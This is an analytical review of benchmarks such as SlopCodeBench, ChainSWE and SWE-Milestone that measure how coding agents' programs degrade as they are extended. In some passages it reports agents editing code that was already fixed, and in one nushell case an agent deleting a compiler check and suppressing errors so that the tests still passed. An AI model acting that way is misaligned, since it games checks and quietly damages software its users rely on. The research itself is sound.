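If agents treat existing code as deliberate, we would expect them to leave its mistakes alone too. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a program change a few nearby lines while an agent was fixing a bug. The change looked plausible but conflicted with the fix, and a message told the agent that the user had made it. Across nine models and 200 tasks, the resolve rate fell by 7.7 points on average. Harmless edits lowered it by only 0.1 points in the seven models that received them, so the interruption itself did not cause the drop. The researchers audited the runs that had succeeded without the conflicting edit but failed with it, and found the conflicting code still active at the end of 63.3% of them.

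That percentage covers only failures, and the edit caused models to fail just 15.9% of the tasks they normally solved. The strongest models were barely affected. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5. In its few failed tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 more often replaced the conflicting code with other incorrect code than left it in place. On a set of 25 longer tasks, however, GPT 5.5 lost 8 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10.

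Some of the agents may have deferred to the user rather than the code. But when the researchers made the same edits without any message, all four models they tested still did worse, by 1.0 to 9.5 points.

Stronger models did better at this in Tan and colleagues' experiment, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT 5.5, had the largest drop in Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks. The results may differ because Tan and colleagues' edits stopped the fix from working, giving the agent a reason to investigate, while nothing in Sun and colleagues' tasks pointed to a missing safety check. Like the missing check, most design decay leaves the code still passing its tests.

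Agents also change code that is already correct, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they treat existing code as authoritative. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that the repository's latest commit had already fixed. The agents should have left the program alone, though they were free to add tests or documentation. They edited the program in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports that agents reviewing a change with no defect also usually edit the code. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute these unnecessary edits to training on tasks that nearly always require a change.

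They also ran the reverse experiment, using 150 bug reports where the code already contained a weaker model's incorrect fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed nothing in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore edited incorrect code less often (29%) than correct code (35%). The two sets of tasks differ, because the second contains only bugs that the weaker model had failed to fix. But an agent that could judge the existing fix should have edited incorrect fixes far more often than correct ones.

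Once these agents saw something that looked like a fix, they seem to have usually concluded that the work was done. Telling them to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if it was gone, did not improve their judgement much. With that instruction, the two models correctly left working code alone in 80.5% and 88.5% of cases, but also left broken code alone in 81.3% and 93.6%. Both models are now several releases old, so newer models may behave differently.

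An agent might be especially reluctant to question its own code. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that nine models rarely corrected a wrong claim in their own reasoning, but did so more often when the same words appeared to come from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The experiments tested reasoning, not code, but an agent in a new session reads its earlier code like any other file. If the result carries over, the agent should be more willing to question a workaround in a new session than in the session where it wrote the workaround.

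### Writing the same code twice

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents call existing code instead of rewriting it. The benchmark has 75 task chains built on five Python libraries. Each chain has five turns, and each turn asks for new functions that can build on the library and on the agent's own earlier work. Every turn starts a new session with the files still in place. The prompt lists and describes the agent's earlier functions and encourages the agent to reuse them. The researchers ran each of four models in two harnesses, for 3,000 turns in all.

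At the first turn, agents opened 83.6% of the library functions that the reference solution used. By the fifth turn they opened only 35.4%. But they called about 65% of the relevant library functions at the first turn and 61% at the last, averaged over the eight combinations of model and harness, so the drop in reading probably doesn't explain duplicated code. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents copied the calls from their own earlier code without looking at the functions again.

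Agents' use of their own functions declined more, from 83.9% at the second turn, the first at which they had any to reuse, to 69.1% at the fifth. They opened nearly all of these functions at every turn, so when they didn't reuse one, they had usually read it and then written something else.

Agents often wrote much the same code again. Suppose an agent has written `load_prices`, which calls three helper functions to open a file, parse the dates and drop bad rows. If its next piece of code calls those three helpers instead of `load_prices`, the benchmark counts that as a rewrite. By the fifth turn, 50.8% of the chains contained at least one rewrite, while pass rates barely changed.

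Ma and colleagues also tested whether agents needed more information about their earlier work, using the model Qwen3.7-plus in one harness:

| What the prompt contained about earlier turns | Own functions reused | Chains with a rewrite by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| A list of the functions, with encouragement to reuse them | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| The full source code | 29.2% | 94.7% |

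Showing the agent all of its earlier code was no better than giving it no information. Only the prompt with the list encouraged reuse, and that encouragement may explain much of the list's effect. But with the list, the agent explored less and used fewer of the library's functions than it did with no information.

These results rule out the simplest version of the argument, that agents defer to whatever code they find. They are compatible with a narrower version, that agents imitate existing code more than they call it. Qwen3.7-plus tended to write the logic out again when it had the full source in its context. If the original contained a workaround, the copy would probably contain it too, though Ma and colleagues did not check whether the rewrites carried over defects.

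The results also don't show that duplication speeds up, because a steady rate would explain them. A chain that contains a rewrite stays in the count, so the share of such chains can only rise. It was 13.8% after the first turn. If 13.8% of the remaining clean chains had gained a rewrite at every turn, the share after five turns would be 1 − 0.862⁵, or about 52%, which is almost exactly what Ma and colleagues found.

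## Experiments in which agents repeatedly extend their own code

Ma and colleagues gave their agents a mature library and told them which functions to write. In *SlopCodeBench*, the agent begins with an empty folder, designs a program, and then extends it up to seven times. It has to decide for itself which functions to write, and in later sessions it has to build on those decisions.

Orlanski and colleagues have released two versions of SlopCodeBench. The first had 20 problems, 11 models and a comparison with 20 open-source repositories. In *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper*, a blog post about that version, arefiva (2026) accepted the findings as real but asked what they measure. The revised version has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, 15 models and 473 repositories. The main result changed little, with structural erosion rising in 77% of runs, compared with 80% in the first version. A larger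 sample can't answer arefiva's question, because the answer depends on how the benchmark works.

### How the benchmark works

In the problem *code_search*, the agent builds a command-line tool that searches source code. The requirements arrive in five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
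3. Match the structure of the code, using patterns with placeholders that can stand for any piece of code.
4. Add selector rules and automatic fixes.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

The specification covers only what a user of the tool would see, such as the command's options and output format. Orlanski and colleagues let the agent choose the files, functions and classes, because prescribing function names or internal interfaces would give away part of the design. An agent that writes assumptions about Python into every function at checkpoint 1 has a lot to rewrite at checkpoints 2 and 5, while one that keeps the language-specific code in one place only has to add to that place.

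They hide the tests for the same reason, so the agent sees the specification and a few examples and has to work out the unstated edge cases itself. Each checkpoint runs in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the operating system), and only the working folder carries over. The models ran in the harnesses that developers use, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. Each run had a two-hour limit.

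The standard prompt asks for a program that completely solves the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do." It doesn't mention that more requirements will follow. The main results therefore fairly represent how agents code when nobody asks for maintainability, but they may understate how well agents can write maintainable code.

Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates:

- The core rate is the share of checkpoints at which the program passes every test of behaviour that the specification states or shows.
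- The isolated rate also requires it to pass the current checkpoint's tests of error handling and hidden edge cases.
- The strict rate requires all of that plus every test from earlier checkpoints.

If an agent's search tool mishandles one kind of C++ file at checkpoint 2 and the agent never fixes the bug, the tool fails the strict standard at checkpoints 2 to 5, even if every later feature works. It can still pass checkpoints 3 to 5 in isolation.

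The team wrote all the problems by hand. Orlanski, the project lead, said in a January 2026 interview with Snorkel AI, which helped fund the work, that they did so because real repositories mix too many unrelated changes between one feature and the next. The team also discarded problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt. That makes sense for a benchmark, but the pass rates therefore don't indicate how well agents do on ordinary work.

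### What happened to the programs

In one *code_search* solution, most of the decisions had ended up in a single function, `find_matches_in_file()`, by the last checkpoint. It was 117 lines long, with a branch for each kind of rule and further branches for each source of matches inside one loop. The `main()` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for *forge* is a more extreme case. As it grew from 38 lines to 240, its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92, increasing at every checkpoint. If those line counts are source lines, its mass, as *SlopCodeBench* defines it, grew about 18-fold.

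These examples are typical in direction if not in size. Across all the models, the average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. The average complexity of each program's most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. The starting average of 27.5 is already high, so the agents wrote at least one overgrown function before they had any old code to patch.

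Verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs, and nearly all of the increase came from copying. Duplicated structure grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of lines that matched a wasteful pattern grew by only 0.3%. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post about an early round of tests, Orlanski had also described agents copying and pasting code where a developer would restructure it, and ending up with enormous functions. Orlanski reported in early 2026 that both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote overgrown functions, but Opus copied code and let it sprawl, while Codex built too many layers of abstraction.

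In the interview, Orlanski gave the example of a problem about manufacturing in a video game, where the agent writes a calculation at the first checkpoint and is told to reuse it at the fifth. Models often rewrote the logic instead, and got it wrong. Orlanski also said that models avoid well-tested libraries and rarely delete code. These are one researcher's impressions, but the rewriting matches what Ma and colleagues measured.

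### Falling pass rates are weaker evidence

No model solved any problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 had the paper's highest strict rate (14.8%) and isolated rate (28.1%). The share of checkpoints that passed all core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2 times.

The failure to finish any problem would probably have happened even without decay. An agent with a constant 28% chance of passing each checkpoint, regardless of earlier results, would complete a five-checkpoint problem about 0.2% of the time, so the most likely number of complete solutions across 36 problems is zero.

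The fall in the core rate is more interesting, but it has at least three possible causes besides decay:

- Later checkpoints may ask for harder things. Matching code by its structure is harder than finding exact text, whatever state the program is in.
- If an agent crashes partway through a problem, all the remaining checkpoints count as failures, which lowers the later rates.
- A longer program has more existing behaviour that a new feature must fit.

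The other rates fell unevenly. The error-handling rate dropped from 80.1% to 62.2%, but the rate for hidden edge cases dropped only from 62.7% to 57.7%. If messy code were making every kind of work harder, we would expect a larger drop for the edge cases. The mix of tests at each checkpoint probably matters too.

Much of the extra cost may come from agents reading longer programs. The number of lines they changed fell from 97% of the program's length at early checkpoints to about 30% at late ones, yet each checkpoint cost more. Cost is also more strongly linked to a program's length than to its erosion. Longer programs did somewhat worse at the next checkpoint (length had a correlation of −0.21 with the pass rate), but programs are longest at the late checkpoints, which may be the hardest.

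To help separate these causes, a second agent could start from a clean reference solution at each checkpoint and receive the same new requirement. Orlanski and colleagues avoid reference solutions because replacing the agent's code breaks the link between its early decisions and its later trouble. That is a good reason to leave them out of the main test, but comparing the two agents would show how much of the trouble the early decisions caused.

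### Are the human repositories a fair comparison?

Orlanski and colleagues measured verbosity and erosion in up to 30 random commits from each of 473 Python repositories, 13,667 commits in total. The gap between these repositories and the agent programs is large, as the averages given earlier show, and only 18 of the repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. Popularity, measured roughly by GitHub stars, made little difference. Projects with fewer than 100 stars had an average erosion of 0.33, compared with 0.37 for those with at least 10,000. This suggests that the agent programs don't look bad merely because they were compared with famous, carefully maintained projects.

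The comparison of speed is much less reliable. Besides the fivefold figure for erosion, Orlanski and colleagues report that verbosity rose about seven times faster per step in agent programs than in human projects. But a step in a human project is the gap between two sampled commits, which can be any length. With 30 samples, the gap is about 100 commits in a project of 3,000 commits and a single commit in a project of 30.

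Agents extended their programs 4.4 times per problem on average, and erosion rose by 0.0264 per step, or about 0.12 over a whole problem. A repository with 30 samples whose erosion rose at the human median of 0.0053 per step would gain about 0.15 over its history. By this count, agents did no more damage over a problem than people do over the life of a project. But 13 of the 15 models finished an average problem in about 80 minutes or less, and most human projects take far longer to build up a comparable history.

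Program size distorts the comparison in the other direction, because verbosity and erosion are ratios. Adding 200 wasteful lines to a 1,000-line program with a verbosity of 0.20 raises its verbosity to 400 ÷ 1,200 = 0.33. Adding 200 wasteful lines to a 100,000-line program with the same verbosity raises it only to 0.202, so the small program's increase is about 80 times as large. The agents' programs were new, while the human sample includes projects of up to two million lines, so this arithmetic could explain part of the agents' faster rise.

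The averages also differ in kind, as the human figures are medians while the agents' figures appear to be means. If a few repositories decay quickly and most hardly change, the median is much lower than the mean. For example, five repositories with invented slopes of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.010 and 0.060 have a median of 0.005 and a mean of 0.015. An agent slope of 0.0264 is about five times that median but less than twice that mean.

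Counting how often the scores rose avoids most of these problems, since it doesn't depend on how large each step was. Erosion still rose more often in agent runs (77%) than in human repositories (53%). Verbosity rose almost as often in human repositories (256 of 378, or 68%) as in agent runs (75.5%). Human projects also seem to get more verbose as they age, and the median repository ended 36% more verbose than it started.

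Two other differences affect how the level of the agents' scores compares with that of human projects. Many of the 36 problems call for parsers, query engines and command-line tools with dozens of options, which tend to need functions with many branches, while the human sample also includes web frameworks and scientific libraries. Some projects also duplicate code for a reason. The `transformers` library from Hugging Face scores 0.451 for verbosity, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

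The human sample may also include AI-assisted code in its later commits. In the 321 repositories with enough commits from both before and after January 2024, the median shift was +0.002 for verbosity and +0.014 for erosion. Orlanski and colleagues call this far below what an agent adds in a single checkpoint, but that is true only of verbosity, which agents raised by 0.0144 per checkpoint. The erosion shift is about half of what an agent adds per checkpoint, though it may just reflect the projects getting older.

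A better comparison would have human developers work through the same 36 specifications. Until then, the benchmark gives fairly strong evidence that agents concentrate complexity more than people do and that this usually gets worse as they extend a program, but only weak evidence that they do it five times faster.

### Does the decay speed up?

If decay compounded, the scores would rise faster over time. Orlanski and colleagues plot the average scores over five phases of a problem, but they report a single slope for each metric and don't test whether the increase speeds up.

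Erosion and verbosity are also poor measures of whether decay is accelerating. Both are shares, so neither can exceed 1. A program with an erosion score of 0.75 can gain at most 0.25 more, so its score must eventually level off even if the code is getting worse faster and faster. Counts have no such limit, but two data points can't show whether growth is accelerating. The rise from 3.6 complex functions to 23.7, over an average of 4.4 extensions, is equally consistent with adding 4.5 functions per extension and with growing 53% per extension.

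Orlanski did say in the interview that "the erosion compounds at every single step", but in context this seems to mean that patches pile up, which they would also do at a constant rate. In the same answer, Orlanski seemed to concede that erosion had not been entirely bad for the models. That agrees with the near-zero correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint, which should be clearly negative if messy code made the next step go wrong. Erosion might still do harm over more than seven extensions, or harm that the tests don't cover, but *SlopCodeBench* has not shown either.

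The benchmark also cannot show whether agents do worse on their own code than on human code, because every agent in it extends its own code. A first step would be to give one model's program to another model at the same checkpoint, which would change the code's author but keep the requirement the same.

### Newer models

The paper's newest models are GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, and several generations have followed. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, listed 34 runs in November 2026. For the older models, its scores match the paper's. This table shows some of the newer models beside the paper's latest ones:

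| Model | Effort setting | Strict rate | Core rate | Structural erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 67.9% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 68.4% | 0.75 | 0.36 | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
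| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

The best strict pass rate has risen from 14.8% to 16.3%, or from 29 checkpoints to 32. Claude models improved more, but only enough to match GPT 5.5. A strict pass also requires the program to pass every earlier test, so one edge case missed at the start can hold down the score for a whole problem, however capable the model is.

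Verbosity has improved a lot. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort scored 0.16, below the human repositories' average of 0.19. Erosion has not improved in the same way. GPT-6 Sol's 0.79 at medium effort is the worst score on the leaderboard, and even Fable 5.1's 0.47 is well above the human average of 0.34. The best models' code may therefore no longer be wordier than human code, but it still packs complexity into a few functions.

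The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, mattered about as much as the choice of model. In the same version of Claude Code, Opus 5.5 had an erosion score of 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at extra high. The extra-high runs cost four times as much and produced cleaner programs, but strictly passed three fewer checkpoints, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, it is another sign that cleaner code doesn't reliably come with more passing tests over such short projects.

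The leaderboard lists GPT 5.4 three times with the same effort and harness version, and with erosion scores of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.51. The two lower scores match the paper's runs with prompts that asked for cleaner code or for a plan first. The leaderboard has no column for the prompt, so readers could mistake its best erosion score, 0.28, for the model's ordinary performance. It is also unclear which prompt the newer models received.

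The rules for spotting wasteful code have also changed. The paper describes 137 AST-Grep rules, but the leaderboard describes 341 patterns, which come to 205 unique rules. The leaderboard defines verbosity to include every line that an AST-Grep rule flags, yet the GPT-6 Astra run with a verbosity of 0.16 has 83% of its lines flagged in another column, so the two columns must use different rules or count them differently. The older models' verbosity scores still match the paper, which suggests that the verbosity column kept its original meaning, but the newer models' low scores deserve some caution.

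The leaderboard gives only averages over each run, so it can't show whether newer models' programs still deteriorate as they grow. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, an interview from September 2026, describes an independent rerun by Horthy, the founder of HumanLayer, on six problems with 30 checkpoints in total. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each strictly passed 10 checkpoints. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed eight on one hosting service and seven on another. Every model accumulated defects as the problems went on.

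Horthy warned that the sample was small and that the differences between hosting services were within the margin of error. HumanLayer sells tools that keep engineers in control of what agents do to large codebases, so Horthy has a commercial interest in the result. Tabbit, a browser company that summarised Horthy's original post, reported that the models were Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and that each ran once on each service, but noted that it could not recheck the post.

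The 33% score isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's 16%, because the six problems in Tabbit's list were easier than average. Snorkel AI rates four of them as easy, and those four contain 19 of the 30 checkpoints. Easy problems make up only a third of the full set. On all 36 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol has a strict rate of 14.3%. The rerun therefore supports the general finding that defects build up in newer models' programs too, but it doesn't show whether they build up more slowly than before.

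Horthy also makes the stronger claim that each bad pattern in a codebase raises the chance that the next piece of code will be bad. A rerun that shows only that defects accumulate can't establish this kind of compounding.

### Rebuilding what libraries already provide

*KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu* ("AI agents rewrite existing library functions"; Dobler, 2026), an article in the German trade magazine Dr. Web, reports benchmark results from November. Agents now write better code, but in 73% to 100% of solutions they rebuild functions that a library already provides. Orlanski similarly complained in January that models tend to write their own code for reading data files instead of using pandas, a standard Python data library.

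Nearly every solution can contain a rebuilt library function even when agents use the library most of the time, so this result is compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding that agents called about 65% of the relevant library functions. For example, if a program has ten places where a library function would do, and the agent has an independent 20% chance of writing its own version at each, the chance that the program contains at least one rebuilt function is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

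The erosion and verbosity metrics would mostly miss this kind of waste. A short function that reimplements something in pandas duplicates nothing else in the program, so it doesn't add to the clone count, and if it has few branches it even lowers the erosion score. The team still has to maintain the function, which doesn't get the fixes made to the library's version. The newer models' improvement in verbosity could therefore coexist with duplication that the metric wasn't designed to count.

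## Benchmarks that replay the history of real projects

The programs in *SlopCodeBench* are small, and one research team made up all the requirements. Five other benchmarks take their requirements from real open-source projects. The researchers pick an old version of a project and turn its developers' later changes into a series of written tasks. The agent does the tasks in order, keeping its edits from one to the next. After each task, the researchers run the project's own tests to check that the new feature works and the old ones still do.

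The project history includes the developers' own versions of the code, so researchers can also run every task in a reset mode, where the agent starts from the developers' code instead of its own. The tasks are identical in both modes, so a large gap in the agent's results must come from its earlier work.

### The gap between resetting and continuing

The benchmarks differ mainly in how much work counts as one step. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) uses single bug fixes. It has 100 chains from 54 Python projects, nearly all three bugs long, and the fixes in a chain touch the same files, functions or classes. On average across seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs in reset mode and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes.

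*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-STEPS, a dataset of 168 tasks made from 963 pull requests in six Python projects. Its results come from subsets of 80 and 276 pull requests. On the smaller subset, reset mode overstated success rates by 7.5 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, from 66.3% in reset mode to 43.8%.

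Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, grouped related commits into 98 milestones across seven projects and five programming languages. Their main result is that scores fell from over 80% in reset mode to at most 38% in continuous mode, where Claude Opus 4.6 did best. It would be easy to read this as a pass rate that falls over time, but it compares two modes, and the score is not a pass rate. It combines recall, the share of the required new tests that the agent gets to pass, with precision, which falls when old tests break:

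precision = (new tests fixed + 1) ÷ (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a low value on either one lowers it sharply. The share of milestones that agents completed with no failing tests was much lower, at 13.4% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro.

The 80% also partly reflects how the team wrote the tasks. They revised the specifications until strong models scored 80% to 90% in reset mode, so that score is closer to a target than to an independent finding, although they also checked the specifications in continuous mode.

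*SWE-Chain* (2026) has the largest steps, each a whole release. It contains 155 version upgrades from nine Python packages, arranged in 12 chains. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, and the average across nine combinations of model and harness was 44.8%. The main results don't include a reset mode, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the agents' earlier edits.

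### A score that favours later rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the history more loosely. Each of its 100 tasks has a starting version and a target version of a Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents work toward the target version in rounds rather than redoing the commits. In each round, one agent reads the tests that the target version passes but the current code fails, and writes up to five requirements, which another agent implements. Neither agent may run the tests, and the loop stops after at most 20 rounds.

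After round i, the code gets a progress value a(i). It is 0 if the code passes as many tests as the starting version, 1 if it passes as many as the target, and negative if it passes fewer than at the start. The overall score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over all rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(i) ÷ Σ γⁱ

If γ is 1, every round counts equally, and if γ is larger, later rounds count more. Suppose one agent has a progress value of 0.6 in each of three rounds, and another has 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With γ = 1, both score 0.6. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the first agent still scores 0.6 but the second scores 10.8 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.77.

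EvoScore measures only how many tests pass. Chen and colleagues reason that poorly structured code slows an agent down later, so late results should reflect how maintainable its code is. But a model that is better at hard problems will also do well in late rounds, even if its code is messy.

### Steady success still gives a falling rate

A pass rate can fall even if the agent's ability stays the same, because later steps rely on earlier work that may contain mistakes. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent has an 80% chance of doing the new work correctly at every step and never repairs an earlier mistake. The table shows its chance of passing each step, depending on how much earlier work the step relies on.

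| Step | Relies on nothing earlier | Relies on the previous step | Relies on every earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 33% |

The last column also gives the chance of completing the whole chain up to that point. This chance falls from 80% to 33%, even though the code gets no harder to work with.

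The results from *ChainSWE* fit this pattern. In reset mode, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs. At that rate, they would complete a chain of three bugs 0.589³ = 20% of the time, and they did complete 20.0% of chains.

The same arithmetic applies to the zero-regression rate in *SWE-CI*, the share of tasks in which the agents never broke a working test. The rate was below 25% for most of the 20 models and above 50% for only two, both Claude Opus models. Even a small risk in each round can produce a low rate. An agent with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would get through 20 rounds cleanly only 23% of the time, but through nine rounds 52% of the time. Stronger models did finish in fewer rounds, so they had fewer chances to break anything. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models.

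### Were the later tasks harder?

The later tasks in *SWE-CI* were probably harder, because agents deal with the easy requirements early and leave the hard ones for later rounds. Chen and colleagues give this as their explanation for the later regressions. A falling curve in that benchmark therefore doesn't show whether bad code or hard tasks caused the decline.

Jin and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing the two modes at each position in the chain. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

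| Position in chain | Starting from human code | Starting from its own code |
|---|---|---|
| First bug | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second bug | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third bug | 75.9% | 28.2% |

When the agent started from human code, later bugs were, if anything, easier than earlier ones. The same was broadly true of the other models, so the difficulty of the later bugs can't explain the drop. The agents' earlier edits clearly made later bugs harder to fix, but it is unclear whether this was because they made the design worse or just because they were wrong.

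### Errors that carry over

Even in a well-structured program, the next task may depend on code that doesn't work. Jin and colleagues found that 318 of the 663 failures on second and third bugs (48%) involved bugs that the same model had fixed in reset mode. Some of these would be due to chance, because a model that fixes a bug half the time will often succeed in one run and fail in another. Among failures they could trace to a single shared file, the cause was an earlier omission about nine times as often as an excessive edit.

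In one chain from the MONAI project, the developers' fix for an early bug changed five files. The agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned, and a later test failed because it needed the other changes. This kind of omission is different from messy design and may not even be a mistake, since Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on things the earlier reports never asked for.

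Complete chains, in which the agent fixes every bug, give a rough way to separate wrong code from badly designed code. Each fix after the first builds on agent code that passed its tests. If that code were much harder to build on than human code, complete chains would be much rarer in continuous mode. They fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%, while the share of individual bugs fixed fell by more than 22 points. Most of the drop in bugs fixed therefore seems to have come after an earlier fix had failed. Passing agent code could still be somewhat harder to build on, and chains of three bugs are too short to show slow decay. Patel and colleagues' comparison is a more direct test because it uses only agent code that passed the same tests as the human version.

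In *SWE-Milestone*, the stronger models kept implementing new features at a nearly constant rate, but precision levelled off because old tests broke and stayed broken. Deng and colleagues call this a snowball effect. However, a single early bug can greatly lower this score if the failures it causes persist. Suppose an agent passes all seven new tests at a milestone, but a bug from three milestones ago still breaks 40 old tests. Its precision is 8 ÷ 48 = 17%, and its score is 29%, although it did nothing wrong at this milestone. Inherited test failures made up a growing share of the errors at later milestones. These failures are a real problem for the software's users, but they can accumulate without any decline in its design.

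### Confused agents and vague instructions

In SWE-STEPS, the agent kept its conversation from one pull request to the next, and some failures came from confusing one task with another rather than from the code. Gemini 3 Pro classified Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failures and attributed 20 to the agent working on an earlier task again. In one case, the agent had to fix the pandas function `json_normalize`. It saw passing tests from an earlier pull request, decided that they described the current task, and implemented the earlier feature.

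Shastry and colleagues also tested a simpler coding tool, Aider, and tried clearing its conversation after each pull request. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Aider passed 38.5% of the tests for new features in reset mode and 21.4% when it kept both its code and its conversation. When it kept the code but started a fresh conversation each time, it passed 37.8%, which closed nearly all of the gap. The per-project figures for the fresh-conversation runs duplicate those in another table, so the 37.8% average may be unreliable too.

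Confusion can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in *ChainSWE* did much worse in continuous mode even with a fresh conversation for each bug. They averaged 36.5% with fresh conversations and 36.9% when they kept the same one.

The way a task is described also affects how much an agent breaks. *SWE-Chain* compares five ways of describing the same upgrades to the testing tool pytest. When Claude Opus 4.7 received only a statement of each problem, it passed 62.6% of the tests for new behaviour, but its precision was 7.8% because it broke so many old tests. Adding the expected behaviour and the constraints raised precision to 88.1%, while the share of new tests passed rose only to 66.1%. An agent that breaks existing behaviour may just not know what it is supposed to preserve.

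### People designed the skeleton

In all five benchmarks, the agent starts inside a mature project that people designed, and most of the code usually remains theirs. This probably makes decay look slower than it would be in a project that agents built from nothing. Zhu, Xu and colleagues found that agents tend to follow the code nearest to their task. In these benchmarks, that code mostly reflects years of human decisions. The results therefore apply best to teams that start using agents on an existing product.

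These benchmarks can also penalize an agent for designing the code differently from the original developers. The developers planned each change to fit the code they had at the time, and their tests often depend on particular functions and interfaces. If an agent completes one step in a different but equally good way, the next step may not fit its code. The benchmark then records a failure, even though a reviewer might have preferred the agent's design.

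### What happened to the code itself

Shastry and colleagues ran SonarQube on the agents' code and on the developers' code after the same pull requests. In three of the six projects, the cognitive complexity of the agents' code rose more than that of the developers' code, which sometimes fell. In the other three, the agents' results were flat or erratic, often because the agents hadn't written the code that the task required. Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven pull requests in the haystack project, but SonarQube estimated that its code ended with much more technical debt than the developers' code, which stayed near zero. The evidence is thin, because the subset has only five chains for pandas and two for each of the other projects. As discussed earlier, SonarQube's warnings are also a poor guide to how long later work takes.

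Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the developers' only on tasks that the agents had solved. For 15 of the 20 models, the agents' code scored better on Pylint, a tool that checks style rules such as line length and naming. But all 20 models scored worse than the developers on a maintainability index that takes cyclomatic complexity into account. The agents also changed fewer lines, and Chen and colleagues conclude that developers use the extra lines to improve structure. That may be right, but the developers' version also includes months of other work, some of which the tests may not cover, so the agents' and developers' changes didn't necessarily do the same job.

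The clearest examples of design damage are three cases that Deng and colleagues picked out by hand. In one, the task was to make nushell, a command-line shell, report an error when somebody uses `break` outside a loop. The developers added a check and exempted the one situation where it gave a false alarm. The agent deleted the function the compiler used to check whether it was inside a loop, and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests still passed because another part of the compiler happened to catch the error. Anyone who later needs that check will have to rebuild the function. This is code debt in the strict sense, but three chosen cases can't show how common it is, and Deng and colleagues didn't measure whether it slowed any later milestone.

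### Newer models

The newest models tested in these five papers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are several releases old, so the absolute scores probably understate what current agents can do. Scores were rising quickly. On *SWE-Milestone*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 25.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 36.3% in the same harness. On *SWE-Chain*, Opus 4.6 passed 44.3% of the new tests and Opus 4.7 passed 60.8%, though Opus 4.7 also ran at a higher effort setting.

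The gap between the two modes showed less sign of closing. In *ChainSWE*, Opus 4.5 lost 24 points when it had to continue from its own code, and Opus 4.7 lost 25. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has *SlopCodeBench* scores for newer models, but that benchmark has no reset mode, so the scores can't show whether the gap has closed since.

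## Experiments that compare building on agent code with building on human code

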